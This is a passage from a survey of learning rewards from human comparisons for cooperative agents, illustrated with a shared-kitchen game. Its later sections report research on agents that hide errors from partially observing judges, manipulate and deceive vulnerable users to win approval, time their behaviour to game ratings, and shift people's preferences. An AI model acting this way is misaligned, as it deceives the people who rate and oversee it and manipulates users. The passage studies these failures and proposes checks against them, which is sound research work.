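All three methods did best with a single human policy and full access to it. On the four bodies the paper tests only in this setting, RUNE consistently beat the other two methods. Returns fell when the simulated person instead followed one of three policies, chosen at random for each episode. They fell further for a two-legged "cheetah", where the person moved the front and the agent moved the back, than on the highway, where the agent could finish the task without the person's cooperation.

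Losing access to the human policy lowered performance more clearly. With no access, the agent used random actions in place of the person's, and its returns were much lower in all four tasks the researchers tried. With partial access, the agent had the person's real actions for the first half of training in the highway task and the first tenth in the cheetah task. Its performance dropped sharply as soon as it lost access to them.

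No people took part in these experiments. A script always picked the clip with the higher hidden reward, so it made none of the mistakes a person would. A policy trained by reinforcement learning supplied the human's actions. With the simulated bodies, the hidden reward was the standard reward for moving well, so there was no personal preference to learn. Each learning curve averages only three runs.

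The fall in performance without access probably also overstates the problem, because random actions are about the worst available imitation of a partner. Bhambri and colleagues suggest behaviour cloning as a next step. Still, the experiments show that a reward learned from comparisons isn't enough if the agent practises with a partner who behaves nothing like the person.

Later work has made training with several agents more stable but has done little to involve people. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) trains agents directly from preferences, without first fitting a reward, and reports better results than earlier methods on two standard sets of team tasks. The preferences came from hand-written rules and language models.

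### Getting more out of each answer

People may need to make fewer comparisons if they also say why they chose a clip. Suppose the cook prefers a clip in which she makes a delivery and the agent happens to stand near the onions. From her choice alone, the reward model may learn to reward the agent for standing near the onions. If she also ticks "I made the delivery", the model can learn to reward the delivery instead.

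Nayak and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot driving to a goal around obstacles. For each of 350 pairs of paths, a person picked the better one and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The training loss had three parts:

Loss = choice loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × regularisation

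The regularisation term penalises large rewards and sudden jumps in reward between steps. The researchers then trained the robot on the environment's reward plus a small multiple of the learned one. Three annotators compared the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced each one. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot reached the goal without a collision, and how often the annotators preferred its path, for learned-reward weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

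| Reward model trained on | Reached goal (0.1 / 0.2) | Annotators preferred (0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% / 65% | 33% / 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% / 68% | 65% / 67% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75% / 82% | 68% / 82% |
| All three | 78% / 73% | 67% / 80% |

Adding reasons worked much better than using choices alone, but regularisation did about as well or better without asking the person for reasons. With three annotators and few training runs, the differences among the bottom three rows are hard to interpret. Reasons are therefore worth collecting mainly because they make the reward model easier to inspect, though a reason such as "too close" may also reveal a limit that should be a constraint. The experiment involved no partner, so it doesn't show whether reasons would help to separate the agent's contribution from the person's.

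### Comparing whole policies

People can also compare policies directly if the policies are simple enough to read. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Someone may prefer a tree that performs slightly worse because it is shorter and easier to check. A reward model that adds up rewards over steps can't easily represent that preference, because a tree's length is a property of the whole policy.

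Their method, PASTEL, describes each tree by four features, such as its reward, depth and number of leaves. It assumes that a tree's value to the user is a weighted sum of those features, and estimates the weights from her comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model. An evolutionary algorithm then swaps branches between trees and makes random changes to create new trees that score well under the current weights. The user compares some of these trees, and the program updates the weights and repeats the process.

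PASTEL avoids questions with obvious answers by dropping any tree that another tree equals or beats on every feature. It keeps three separate estimates of the user's weights and has the user compare the pair of trees for which the two possible answers would move those estimates in the most different directions.

The researchers tested PASTEL with 35 simulated users in each of two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving around potholes. On a scale where 1 is about the best achievable match to the user's preferences, it scored 0.99 on the first task after 20 comparisons and 0.98 on the second after 40. Choosing the questions carefully made little difference, since random questions did almost as well (0.99 and 0.97). Continuing to create trees while asking questions mattered much more. When PASTEL asked all its questions about the initial trees and only then created new ones, its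 score on the pothole task fell to 0.72, because few of the initial trees were good ones to ask about.

The method could work with only twenty comparisons because it had just four weights to learn. The designers also have to list in advance every feature of a policy that the user might care about, and the simulated users cared about exactly the features on the list. For a kitchen agent, the list could include the share of soups the person delivers. That share depends on how she plays, so the program would again need a model of her to calculate it.

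Another way to need fewer answers from each person is to use other people's answers. *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation*, presented in 2026, pools existing answers from users who seem to have similar preferences, and can add a few carefully chosen questions. It shows theoretically that pooling covers more of the choices that matter to a user and brings the learned policy closer to the best one. But the method depends on grouping people correctly. If the program groups the cook with people who would rather carry onions, their answers will pull the agent away from what she wants.

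### Learning from recordings alone

Some methods don't ask people for comparisons. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALIGN-GAP, which starts with an agent that is already good at a game and a small number of recordings of people playing it in the desired style. ALIGN-GAP builds its own comparisons by pairing a clip of a person with a clip of the agent and assuming that the person's clip is preferred. It trains the reward model on these pairs with the same loss as before.

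Training the agent directly on this reward often went badly, because the sudden change of goal made it forget what it already knew. ALIGN-GAP makes two changes. It first subtracts a baseline, so that the agent earns nothing for things it already did well:

calibrated reward = R(agent's actions) − R(what the original agent would have done in the same states)

It then moves gradually from the old goal to the new one:

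training reward = (1 − α) × task reward + α × calibrated reward

The weight α rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, the task reward has no weight, so the agent is trained to score well only to the extent that the reward model rewards a high score.

In the main tests, the agents controlled three simulated bodies: the cheetah, a walker and a hopper. The model players were other agents standing in for people, trained with different weights on staying upright, moving forward and saving energy. Each supplied only 10 episodes of recordings. One of the cheetah's model players put ten times the usual weight on moving forward and scored about 105 on the original task. An agent trained directly on the learned reward scored about zero, while ALIGN-GAP brought the agent within a point of the model player. Another model player got no reward for moving forward and scored about 2. ALIGN-GAP lowered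 an agent's score from 103 to within a point of that model player's, so it could also teach an agent to give up points for a different style.

Liu and colleagues also ranked nine agents by how close they came to the model player on that player's own reward. ALIGN-GAP came first in 10 of 12 cases. Its gradual change of goal seems to matter more than its baseline, since removing the gradual change usually lowered its rank more. In some cases, results varied a lot between runs. The researchers also tried two Atari games, using recordings from a public dataset that a program had sorted into three styles.

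None of these tasks involves a partner, and learning from recordings is riskier when there is one. A reward model that learns to tell people from agents may reward anything that sets people apart, including hesitation and mistakes. Like the clone in Carroll and colleagues' experiment, it also learns from what people did, which may not be what they wanted.

In *Learning Preferences Without Interaction for Cooperative AI*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to Overcooked. An agent that learns only from a small set of recorded feedback will meet many situations that the feedback doesn't cover. Their method therefore alternates between learning preferences from the recorded data and practising in the environment to recover the agent's ability to handle varied situations. They report strong results across several preference styles and cooperative scenarios. The person takes no part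 while the agent trains, so the demands on her are low, but the agent can't ask her which preference she holds when the recordings fit more than one.

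## Why people's answers can mislead

Unlike a recording, a person can say what she wants when asked. Comparing clips also takes little skill. Zhang and colleagues liken such guidance to feedback from a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it.

The usual training method treats every answer as a slightly random report on one fixed reward, from someone who saw everything that mattered. If that assumption is wrong, a reward model can predict people's answers well and still misrepresent what they want. Collecting more answers will correct some of these errors but entrench others.

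### Careless and short-sighted judges

People press the wrong key, get bored and forget how a clip began. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated judges with such flaws. They started with a perfect judge, which always picks the clip with the higher hidden reward, and changed one thing at a time. One judge chooses more randomly the closer the two clips are in reward. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is. A short-sighted judge gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. Another judge skips pairs in which neither clip is good, and the last calls pairs with similar rewards a tie.

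Lee and colleagues trained agents with these judges on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, using PEBBLE and a version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both methods often did badly with the judges that chose randomly or made mistakes. On the harder walking task, the judges that could skip or call a tie were more useful than the perfect judge, which had to choose every time. Letting people skip or call a tie is therefore an easy improvement.

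An accidental wrong answer does the most damage when one option is obviously better, because unexpected answers change the reward model most. But more data can correct for random mistakes, though collecting it takes more work. If a judge makes mistakes 10% of the time, asking her the same question three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 2.8%. As the number of repetitions grows, the majority converges on the right answer at any error rate below 50%.

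Repeating a question doesn't help when a judge makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the cook delivers a soup at step 5 of a 50-step clip. If a short-sighted judge gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, that delivery counts for less than 1% of what it would at the last step (0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.009). A practitioner can check for this by showing the same events in a different order and seeing whether the choice changes. Shorter clips reduce the problem, but they also cut off the later consequences of the behaviour.

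Some errors depend on what the clips show. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated judges who err more often when, for example, two clips look alike or their movements differ in force. They tested RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong answers, which was designed for errors that are equally likely on every pair. In some settings, RIME did much worse with the new errors than with uniform ones, and methods without a filter beat it in most settings. A likely reason is that the reward model learns the systematic errors, so the wrong answers no longer look unusual.

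People's answers can contradict the task reward more often than random guesses would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two sets of human comparisons of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, 60% and 55% of the answers disagreed with the task's reward. The paper treats this as noise and finds in a separate simulation that all the tested methods get worse as the error rate nears 50%. But random guessing would produce about 50% disagreement, so the 60% suggests that people were judging something else. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's score on the screen. The paper reports that in comparisons of the kind it illustrates, most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip, because high-scoring behaviour can look clumsy. This is weak evidence because the paper gives no counts, but an answer that contradicts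 the task reward may be the preference the agent should learn.

A better test for carelessness is whether people give the same answer when they see the same pair again. Newer training methods can also limit the damage. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) rewards an agent for behaving like the clips people preferred, and reports more stable results than earlier methods across realistic error rates. *TREND* (2025) adds a few expert demonstrations, which helped even when the answers came from a vision-language model and up to 40% of them were wrong. But demonstrations again require someone skilled at the task, and they won't show who the cook wants to make the deliveries.

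### Outcomes or decisions

Suppose the cook compares two clips that contain no delivery. In one, the agent puts the third onion in the pot, which starts the soup, and in the other it wanders about. Both clips have a return of zero under the task reward, so a model based on return predicts that she is equally likely to choose either. She will almost certainly choose the first, because it leaves the team better off. A reward model that assumes she is adding up rewards can fit her choice only by rewarding the placement of the onion itself, and the agent may then learn to prioritize filling pots over serving soup.

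Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions. They measure this with regret, which is how much each action lowers the return that is still achievable:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

Here V\*(s) is the expected return from playing optimally from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterward. A clip in which every action is optimal has zero regret. The prediction formula is the same, except that lower regret replaces higher return.

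One example compares a clip of a car speeding toward a brick wall with a clip of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. If the first clip stops before the impact, it has the higher return, but most people would prefer the second. The two models also differ when chance is involved. A clip of someone winning the lottery has a high return, although buying the ticket was a bad decision.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people the point values in a simple delivery-van game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average loss in predicting their answers was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret fits better but leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. It also led to near-optimal driving more often than return when there were few answers to learn from, though both models always did so with large sets.

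More data doesn't always fix the return model. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy. If the true reward for each step toward a goal is −1 and the learned reward is +1, the best policy under the learned reward is never to reach the goal. This problem disappears when every episode has the same length, as in the kitchen experiments with fixed rounds.

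Regret has a weakness in shared tasks, because the best action depends on what the partner will do next. Calculating regret for a kitchen agent would again require a model of its human partner. Using regret also assumes that the partner can recognise a good decision. The 2023 paper *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when people judge decisions but the training method treats their answers as judgements of reward.

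In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried changing how people answer instead of changing the model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common name for training on people's judgements.) They used the same delivery game and compared each change with a control group.

| Change | People per group | Answers moved toward return | Answers moved toward regret |
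|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, ask about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret. Rewording the question is the easiest change to make, but its effects were small and sometimes unintended. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes significantly moved answers toward regret.

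Teaching people how to judge also has limits. Calculating regret seems to have tired people before they reached the second game, though people's answers in that game were already close to the regret model without teaching. People who learned to judge by return did so more consistently, but their answers produced a worse reward model than the control group's, which the researchers attribute to what the return model leaves out.

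These participants had all learned the correct point values beforehand, but nobody can teach the cook how much she enjoys delivering soup. If a developer asks her about "better decision-making", she might reward a fast agent that takes the deliveries away from her. It would be safer to ask which round she would rather have played. The developer can then fit both models to her answers and check which better predicts answers left out of training.

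### Judges who see only part of what happened

A person who cooks with an agent spends much of the round watching her own hands. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the agent has the full picture but the judge doesn't. She must then fill the gaps with her own beliefs, and her answers reflect the return she expects given what she saw:

apparent return = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

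Here o is what she observed, B(s | o) is the probability she gives to each course of events s that could have produced o, and G(s) is the true return of s. With enough comparisons, ordinary training finds the policy with the highest apparent return.

In one example, an agent installs software and the judge reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages, so if the log is empty, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6 because it is harder to repair, and a skipped installation 0. A judge who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure values that log at −0.6, so hiding the failure looks much better to her than showing it. Hiding it looks better as long as she puts that chance below about 83%.

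Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", where the agent raises its apparent return by making the judge overestimate its return more. The opposite fault is "overjustification", where the agent gives up real value so that the judge won't underestimate its work. In their second example, the agent proves that an installation succeeded by printing a long log that the user would rather not see. A kitchen agent might carry every onion past the cook before putting it in the pot. Suppose that any given course of events looks the same to the judge each time it happens. Lang and colleagues prove that if training on apparent return then leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal instead of one that is, that policy must show at least one of the two faults.

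More comparisons from the same viewpoint don't help. The best check is to show people some of the clips again with the missing parts included, and see how many answers change. Developers could also include the judge's limited view in the reward model. In four small simulated cases where ordinary training failed, this led to the best policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the answers fitted several rewards equally well, so no amount of data could have shown which reward was right. The method also requires developers to know what the judge believes about the parts she can't see, and they usually don't.

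### Agents that learn to please

An agent can raise its ratings by working better, but also by influencing the person who rates it. Suppose a cook wants to deliver the dishes herself, and the rating screen appears after every fifth dish. An agent that has learned this timing can deliver four dishes itself and leave her the fifth. It may get excellent ratings even though it makes most of the deliveries, especially if she remembers mainly the last few steps.

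In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, similar to clicks on a thumbs-up button. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to these tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show how common it is with real people.

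An agent can learn to manipulate a small group of users without this showing in its average rating, and a small audit can miss it too. A random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the total. Warning signs include ratings that rise while a measure left out of training stays flat, and behaviour that changes sharply from one type of user to another. Collecting more ratings makes the problem worse if it gives the agent more practice at earning them. It helps to get some judgements from people the agent can't influence, such as independent reviewers of full recordings. If another language model filters the training data, the agent could learn to satisfy that model too.

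### Preferences that change

The agent may cause the cook to change her mind about deliveries. For example, a dish might be worth 1.5 points to her if she delivers it and 1 if the agent does. If the agent does all the delivering for a month, she may get used to carrying onions, and the values may reverse. If they serve nine dishes this way, the result is worth 9 by her old preference and 13.5 by her new one. If the agent had left the deliveries to her, they would have served eight dishes, worth 12 by her old preference. An agent that maximises her satisfaction at the end of the month therefore does better by changing what she wants.

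*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes such cases with a "Dynamic Reward" Markov decision process. The reward depends on a preference θ as well as on states and actions, and the agent's actions can change θ. The value of an event can then depend on which version of the person judges it. The paper compares eight natural definitions of a well-aligned agent and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be useful. Judging the agent by her original preference, for instance, would protect her from its influence, but the agent would keep handing her plates even after she had come to prefer onions for reasons of her own.

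Developers can check whether a person's answers have changed by asking the same questions again after a few weeks. To find out whether the agent caused the change, they need a comparison group that worked with a different agent. Dating the answers and giving recent ones more weight keeps the reward model current, but also lets the agent benefit from any change it caused. Developers can measure the change with more data, but they can't use that data to settle whether the earlier or later preference should count.

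### Many people, one reward model

Developers often combine answers from many people because one person rarely gives enough. Suppose 60% of people want the agent to deliver the soup and 40% want to do it themselves, and everyone answers consistently. In the pooled data, the clip in which the agent delivers wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns a gap of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

in its favour. A single person with a mild preference, who picks that clip six times out of ten, would produce exactly the same gap. For her, an agent that always delivers is a reasonable choice. For the group, it disappoints the same 40% of people every time. A million more anonymous answers would only estimate the 0.41 more precisely.

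Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who is answering. In their example, a college-advice chatbot learns mostly from well-off students, who have no use for information about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave this out, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the few who need it.

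They also prove that pooled comparisons amount to a voting rule. With unlimited answers about randomly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of winning against the others. This can give surprising results. Add a third option to the kitchen example, in which the two cooks take turns delivering. Suppose the 60% rank the options as agent, person, turns, and the 40% rank them as person, turns, agent. The average chances of winning are then:

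- agent delivers: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- person delivers: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- take turns: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

An option that nobody puts first has moved the highest reward from "agent delivers" to "person delivers", although 60% of people like "agent delivers" best.

This also gives people a reason to answer dishonestly. If the 60% claim to like taking turns better than delivering themselves, the score for "person delivers" falls to 0.4 and their favourite wins. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes answered strategically, overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

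A simple way to detect a divided group is to record who gave each answer and ask each person the same question twice. Someone who answers at random, picking the agent's delivery 60% of the time, will give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the group is instead divided between people with firm views, everyone will repeat their answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each option instead of one number. A wide range is a sign of hidden context. They tested this on chatbot data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. The method detected the mixture, and avoiding responses with a wide range made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to trick prompts. But a kitchen agent can't infer from a wide range which kind of person it is working with. *Deployable Human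 Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead learns a set of representative rewards from people with diverse preferences, and tests them with simulated judges that combine several of the faults in *B-Pref*. The agent would still have to find out which reward suits its partner.

### Why comparisons are still worth collecting

The alternatives to comparisons have problems too. A developer who writes a reward by hand has to put a number on the cook's enjoyment, and learning from demonstrations requires people who can do the task well. Comparisons remain a low-effort way to learn about a preference that nobody can write down.

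Using every answer on new pairs of clips is a mistake, because that mainly reduces random error. With 1,000 answers to collect, a developer might use 100 to repeat earlier questions to the same people, 100 to show clips again with the missing parts included, and 100 to ask again after people have worked with the agent for a while. Having only 700 answers about new pairs would make the reward model slightly less precise, but the other 300 would help the developer tell whether its errors come from carelessness, a limited view, a change of mind or disagreement between people, which call for different remedies.

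## Training one agent for many possible preferences

A developer can train a single agent to work with people who have different preferences, before knowing which preferences its partner will hold. One method assigns a weight to each of several behaviours, such as −1 for delivering a dish and +1 for putting an onion in the pot. The training program draws new weights at random before each episode and adds them to a cook's reward, so training covers cooks who favour deliveries, cooks who avoid them and many in between.

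If the weights belong to the agent and the agent observes them, a person can later set them by hand. If they belong to a simulated partner and the agent can't observe them, the agent has to respond to the partner's apparent preferences.

### Weights that a person can set

McDonald and Gonzalez call their version Behavior Shaping. It trains a conditioned policy, which receives the weights as an extra input along with its view of the kitchen. The weights also change the agent's reward:

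r′ = r + ω₁ × (agent delivers) + ω₂ × (agent adds an onion) + ω₃ × (agent plates a soup)

Here r is the task reward, which pays both cooks 1 point when either of them delivers a dish. Each bracket is 1 at a step when the agent itself does the thing named and 0 otherwise. Training then runs like this:

1. Before an episode, the program draws three weights for each cook from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
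2. One network controls both cooks. When it acts for a cook, it receives that cook's view and that cook's weights, but not the partner's weights.
3. Each cook earns the shared task reward plus its own bonuses and penalties.
4. PPO adjusts the network to earn more, and the next episode starts with new weights.

Suppose the agent's weight on delivering is −1 and its other weights are 0. It gains 1 − 1 = 0 if it delivers a dish and 1 if its partner does. The agent therefore learns to leave deliveries to its partner, which is what the cook in the running example wants. With a weight of +1, it gains 2 by delivering a dish and 1 by letting her deliver it, so it will try to deliver dishes before she does.

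At weights in between, whether the agent delivers the soup or leaves it to her depends on how long she takes. At −0.5, the agent gains 0.5 by delivering now. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting for her to deliver is worth more only if she does so within about 69 steps. Even at −1, the agent may deliver the soup if she never comes for it, because that frees the pot for the next one.

Since neither cook sees the other's weights, the agent also practises with partners who have many different preferences. It should therefore work better with unfamiliar partners than an ordinary self-play agent, even if nobody adjusts its settings.

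McDonald and Gonzalez tested this with 59 people, who each made two comparisons in each of five kitchens. For each comparison, participants played 45 seconds with a self-play agent and 45 seconds with the Behavior Shaping agent, then said which they preferred. The researchers set all the weights to 0 and did not show them to participants. In four kitchens, teams delivered significantly more dishes with the Behavior Shaping agent, and most people preferred it.

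The exception was Forced Coordination, a kitchen in which the cooks work in separate areas. The left-hand cook can only pass supplies to the right-hand cook, who does all the cooking and serving. Only the right-hand cook can do any of the three weighted behaviours, so the left-hand cook's weights had no effect on how it played. The agent was always the right-hand cook in the test, and it had trained with little variety in left-hand partners. McDonald and Gonzalez add that the left-hand cook probably learned its own job less well, because its partner sometimes had reason to avoid cooking. This could have affected the test only indirectly, since people played the left-hand cook. A weight on passing supplies might have helped.

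Plain self-play is also a weak baseline. The experiment doesn't show whether Behavior Shaping does better than methods that train with a population of partners.

### What people did with the settings

In a second experiment, 116 people could change the agent's behaviour. They had one setting for "Delivering Dishes", which covered both plating and delivery, and another for "Onions in Pot". They could set each to "Encourage" (+1), "Neutral" (0) or "Discourage" (−1).

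Each participant played in two kitchens. In each, they played three rounds with a partner whose settings they could change, three with a partner whose settings they could see but not change, and three with a partner whose settings were hidden. The program picked the fixed and hidden settings at random for each participant, but never picked settings that discouraged both behaviours. For a tenth round, participants chose which kind of partner they wanted. They earned a bonus for every dish.

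After each round they rated the partner on a 21-step scale. The table gives the estimated differences in ratings from a partner with hidden settings, holding the team's score, the kitchen and the settings constant. The last column shows how much one extra dish raised the rating.

| Rating | Fixed settings, shown | Settings chosen by the person | One extra dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.76 | +2.09 | +0.90 |
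| Effective | +0.39 (not significant) | +1.55 | +1.25 |
| Enjoyable | +0.18 (not significant) | +1.39 | +1.23 |

Seeing the settings made the partner more predictable, and being able to change them made little further difference to predictability. But only being able to change them made the partner clearly more enjoyable, and this effect was slightly larger than that of an extra dish. In every kitchen, the researchers' model of the final choice predicts that most people would pick the partner whose settings they could change.

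Letting people choose the settings can also make the partner less enjoyable. When the settings were visible, participants rated how well the partner had followed them. Each extra point on that rating went with 0.57 more points of enjoyment if the settings were fixed, and 0.73 if the participant had chosen them. Enjoyment therefore falls more when a partner seems to ignore settings the person chose. On these estimates, a partner with chosen settings stops being more enjoyable than one with fixed settings when its obedience rating falls about five points below average. This threshold is rough because the ratings are impressions, and someone who enjoyed a round may rate everything about it generously.

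People did not always choose the highest-scoring settings in the final round, so they may have wanted more than the bonus, or not known which settings scored best. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. In a fourth, Counter Circuit, they split between two settings that both scored below the best. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, the vast majority encouraged everything, which makes sense because the agent had to do all the cooking and serving.

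McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people accepted a lower score to have a predictable partner, since an agent with one job is easy to anticipate. The participants may also have wanted a particular job for themselves, or they may not have known which settings scored best, because three rounds are too few to try all nine combinations.

### Partners who all want soup

Configuring an agent to suit a person takes time, and the person may not know what to ask for. The alternative is to train the agent with many different partners, so that it learns to adjust to whoever it works with.

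Strouse and colleagues did this with Fictitious Co-Play, the method behind the agent that people preferred to every rival in their kitchen study. In the first of its two stages, 32 pairs of cooks learn by self-play from different random starting points, so they settle on different conventions. The program saves each pair before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end of training. This produces 96 partners, from complete beginners to experts, without extra training.

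In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn from this pool. The partners no longer learn, so the agent has to do all the adapting. Its network has a memory, which lets it react to what the partner did earlier in the round.

The agent needed to train with beginners as well as fully trained partners. When Strouse and colleagues used only the 32 fully trained partners, the agent's average deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a model trained to imitate human players, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. The agent trained with both kinds of partner also scored significantly higher with people.

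Training with varied partners also made the agent more flexible. In kitchens with two pots, the agent used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, perhaps because it got stuck behind people less often.

But the partners differ only in convention and skill, so a beginner is worse at making soup but doesn't want to make a different one. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't teach an agent to infer people's preferences in general. They also warn that it may produce poor partners if people approach the task in a way the reward doesn't reflect. The tomato lover whose soup the agent spoiled with onions is an example.

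### Partners with tastes of their own

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* changes the first stage to handle the tomato lover. In its method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, each training partner has its own hidden weights on events such as picking up a tomato, and learns alongside a teammate that earns only the task reward. These partners resemble the test partners that Wang and colleagues later built.

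Random weights often produce partners that behave alike, so the method filters them. It counts how often each event happens in a partner's games, then builds a pool by repeatedly adding the partner whose counts differ most from those of the partners already in it. In the main experiments, the pool held 36 partners, half with unusual preferences and half trained on the task reward alone. Keeping the near-duplicates made the final agent significantly worse in two of the three kitchens where the researchers tried it.

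The final agent then trains with partners drawn from the pool. If its partner has put two tomatoes in the pot, the agent does best to add a third, because a tomato soup earns a reward and a mixed soup earns nothing. After enough episodes with such partners, the agent learns to treat the tomatoes as a sign of what its partner will do next.

The paper proves that any fixed way of playing is optimal under some hidden reward. This guarantees little, because a reward of 0 for everything makes every way of playing optimal. The proof doesn't show that weights on a short list of events will produce the preferences people have.

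In simulation, the new agent had a large advantage when its partner's preferences mattered. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the team averaged 278 points with the new agent and 16 with a Fictitious Co-Play agent. Two related methods did little better than Fictitious Co-Play. When the partners were models trained to imitate human play and the kitchens had only onions, the new agent did little or no better than its best rivals.

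The researchers then tested four agents with 60 volunteers, split across five kitchens. Participants first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, and they clearly preferred the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent. They then played for the highest score. In the kitchen where tomatoes were far away, this agent correctly added 1.41 tomatoes per game to a pot that already held some, while the other three never did. It still added onions to a partner's tomatoes 0.21 times per game, but the others did so about twice as often. When people preferred onions, all four agents scored about the same, so learning to work with people who preferred tomatoes had barely lowered its score.

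Part of the agent's advantage had nothing to do with preferences. In a kitchen with three pots, its teams scored 383 points, while teams with other agents scored at most 324, mainly because it also used the middle pot. The researchers say on the paper's website that it was the only agent that made way for the person in the ring-shaped kitchen. Each kitchen had only about 12 participants, so comparisons within a single kitchen are rough.

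A more basic limit of the method is that the final agent is rewarded only for soup, even though its partner has hidden preferences. It learns to respect a preference when ignoring it would lose the team points, as with the tomatoes. But the task reward is the same whoever delivers the soup, so the agent has no incentive to let a cook deliver just because she likes to. It will leave the deliveries to her if racing her to the pot wastes time. To make the agent take her enjoyment into account, training would also have to give it her hidden reward, which is the idea behind assistance games.

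### Recognising a kind of partner

An agent trained with a varied pool of partners has to use one network both to recognise its partner and to respond. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) separates these two tasks in its TALENTS method. The kitchen is harder than the original, with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders.

The partners used in the test with people were based on nine behaviour preferences, including chopping ingredients, washing plates and delivering dishes. The researchers divided these into three groups of three. Each behaviour in a group earned the partner either a bonus or a penalty, such as +20 or −30 for delivering, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations per group and 24 partners in all.

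The researchers recorded hundreds of games with these partners and used them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers. It compressed 50 steps of a cook's play into eight numbers and used those to predict the next 50 actions. Cooks with similar plans ended up with similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped the cooks into kinds of partner.

The agent is again a conditioned policy, but its extra input describes the partner. In each training episode, the program picks a cluster, generates a partner from it and tells the agent which one it picked. With a new partner, the agent has to guess. Each cluster predicts the partner's next action, and its weight changes according to how well it predicted:

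new weight ∝ old weight × p^0.2

where p is the probability the cluster gave to what the partner actually did. The program rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. It then keeps 60% of each and shares the remaining 40% equally among the clusters. The agent plays the response it learned for the cluster with the most weight.

The sharing step lets the agent adapt quickly when people change their minds. In an invented example with two clusters, "likes to deliver" and "likes onions", a person delivers for 50 steps. At each step, the first cluster gives her action a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.4. Then she switches to onions and the probabilities reverse. Without sharing, the first cluster would have 1,024 times the weight of the second by the time she switched, and the agent would need about 50 more steps to undo that. With sharing, the first cluster's weight never rises above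 about 0.55, so the agent switches to the second cluster after two steps. However, a couple of odd moves can also make it switch when her preference hasn't changed.

When the researchers swapped one simulated partner for another halfway through a round, a version without sharing did not detect the change and earned less in the second half. TALENTS had the highest average score with 12 simulated partners it had not trained with in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. There, a simpler agent trained directly with the population did better, scoring 79 to TALENTS's 57 when both trained on the 24 partners.

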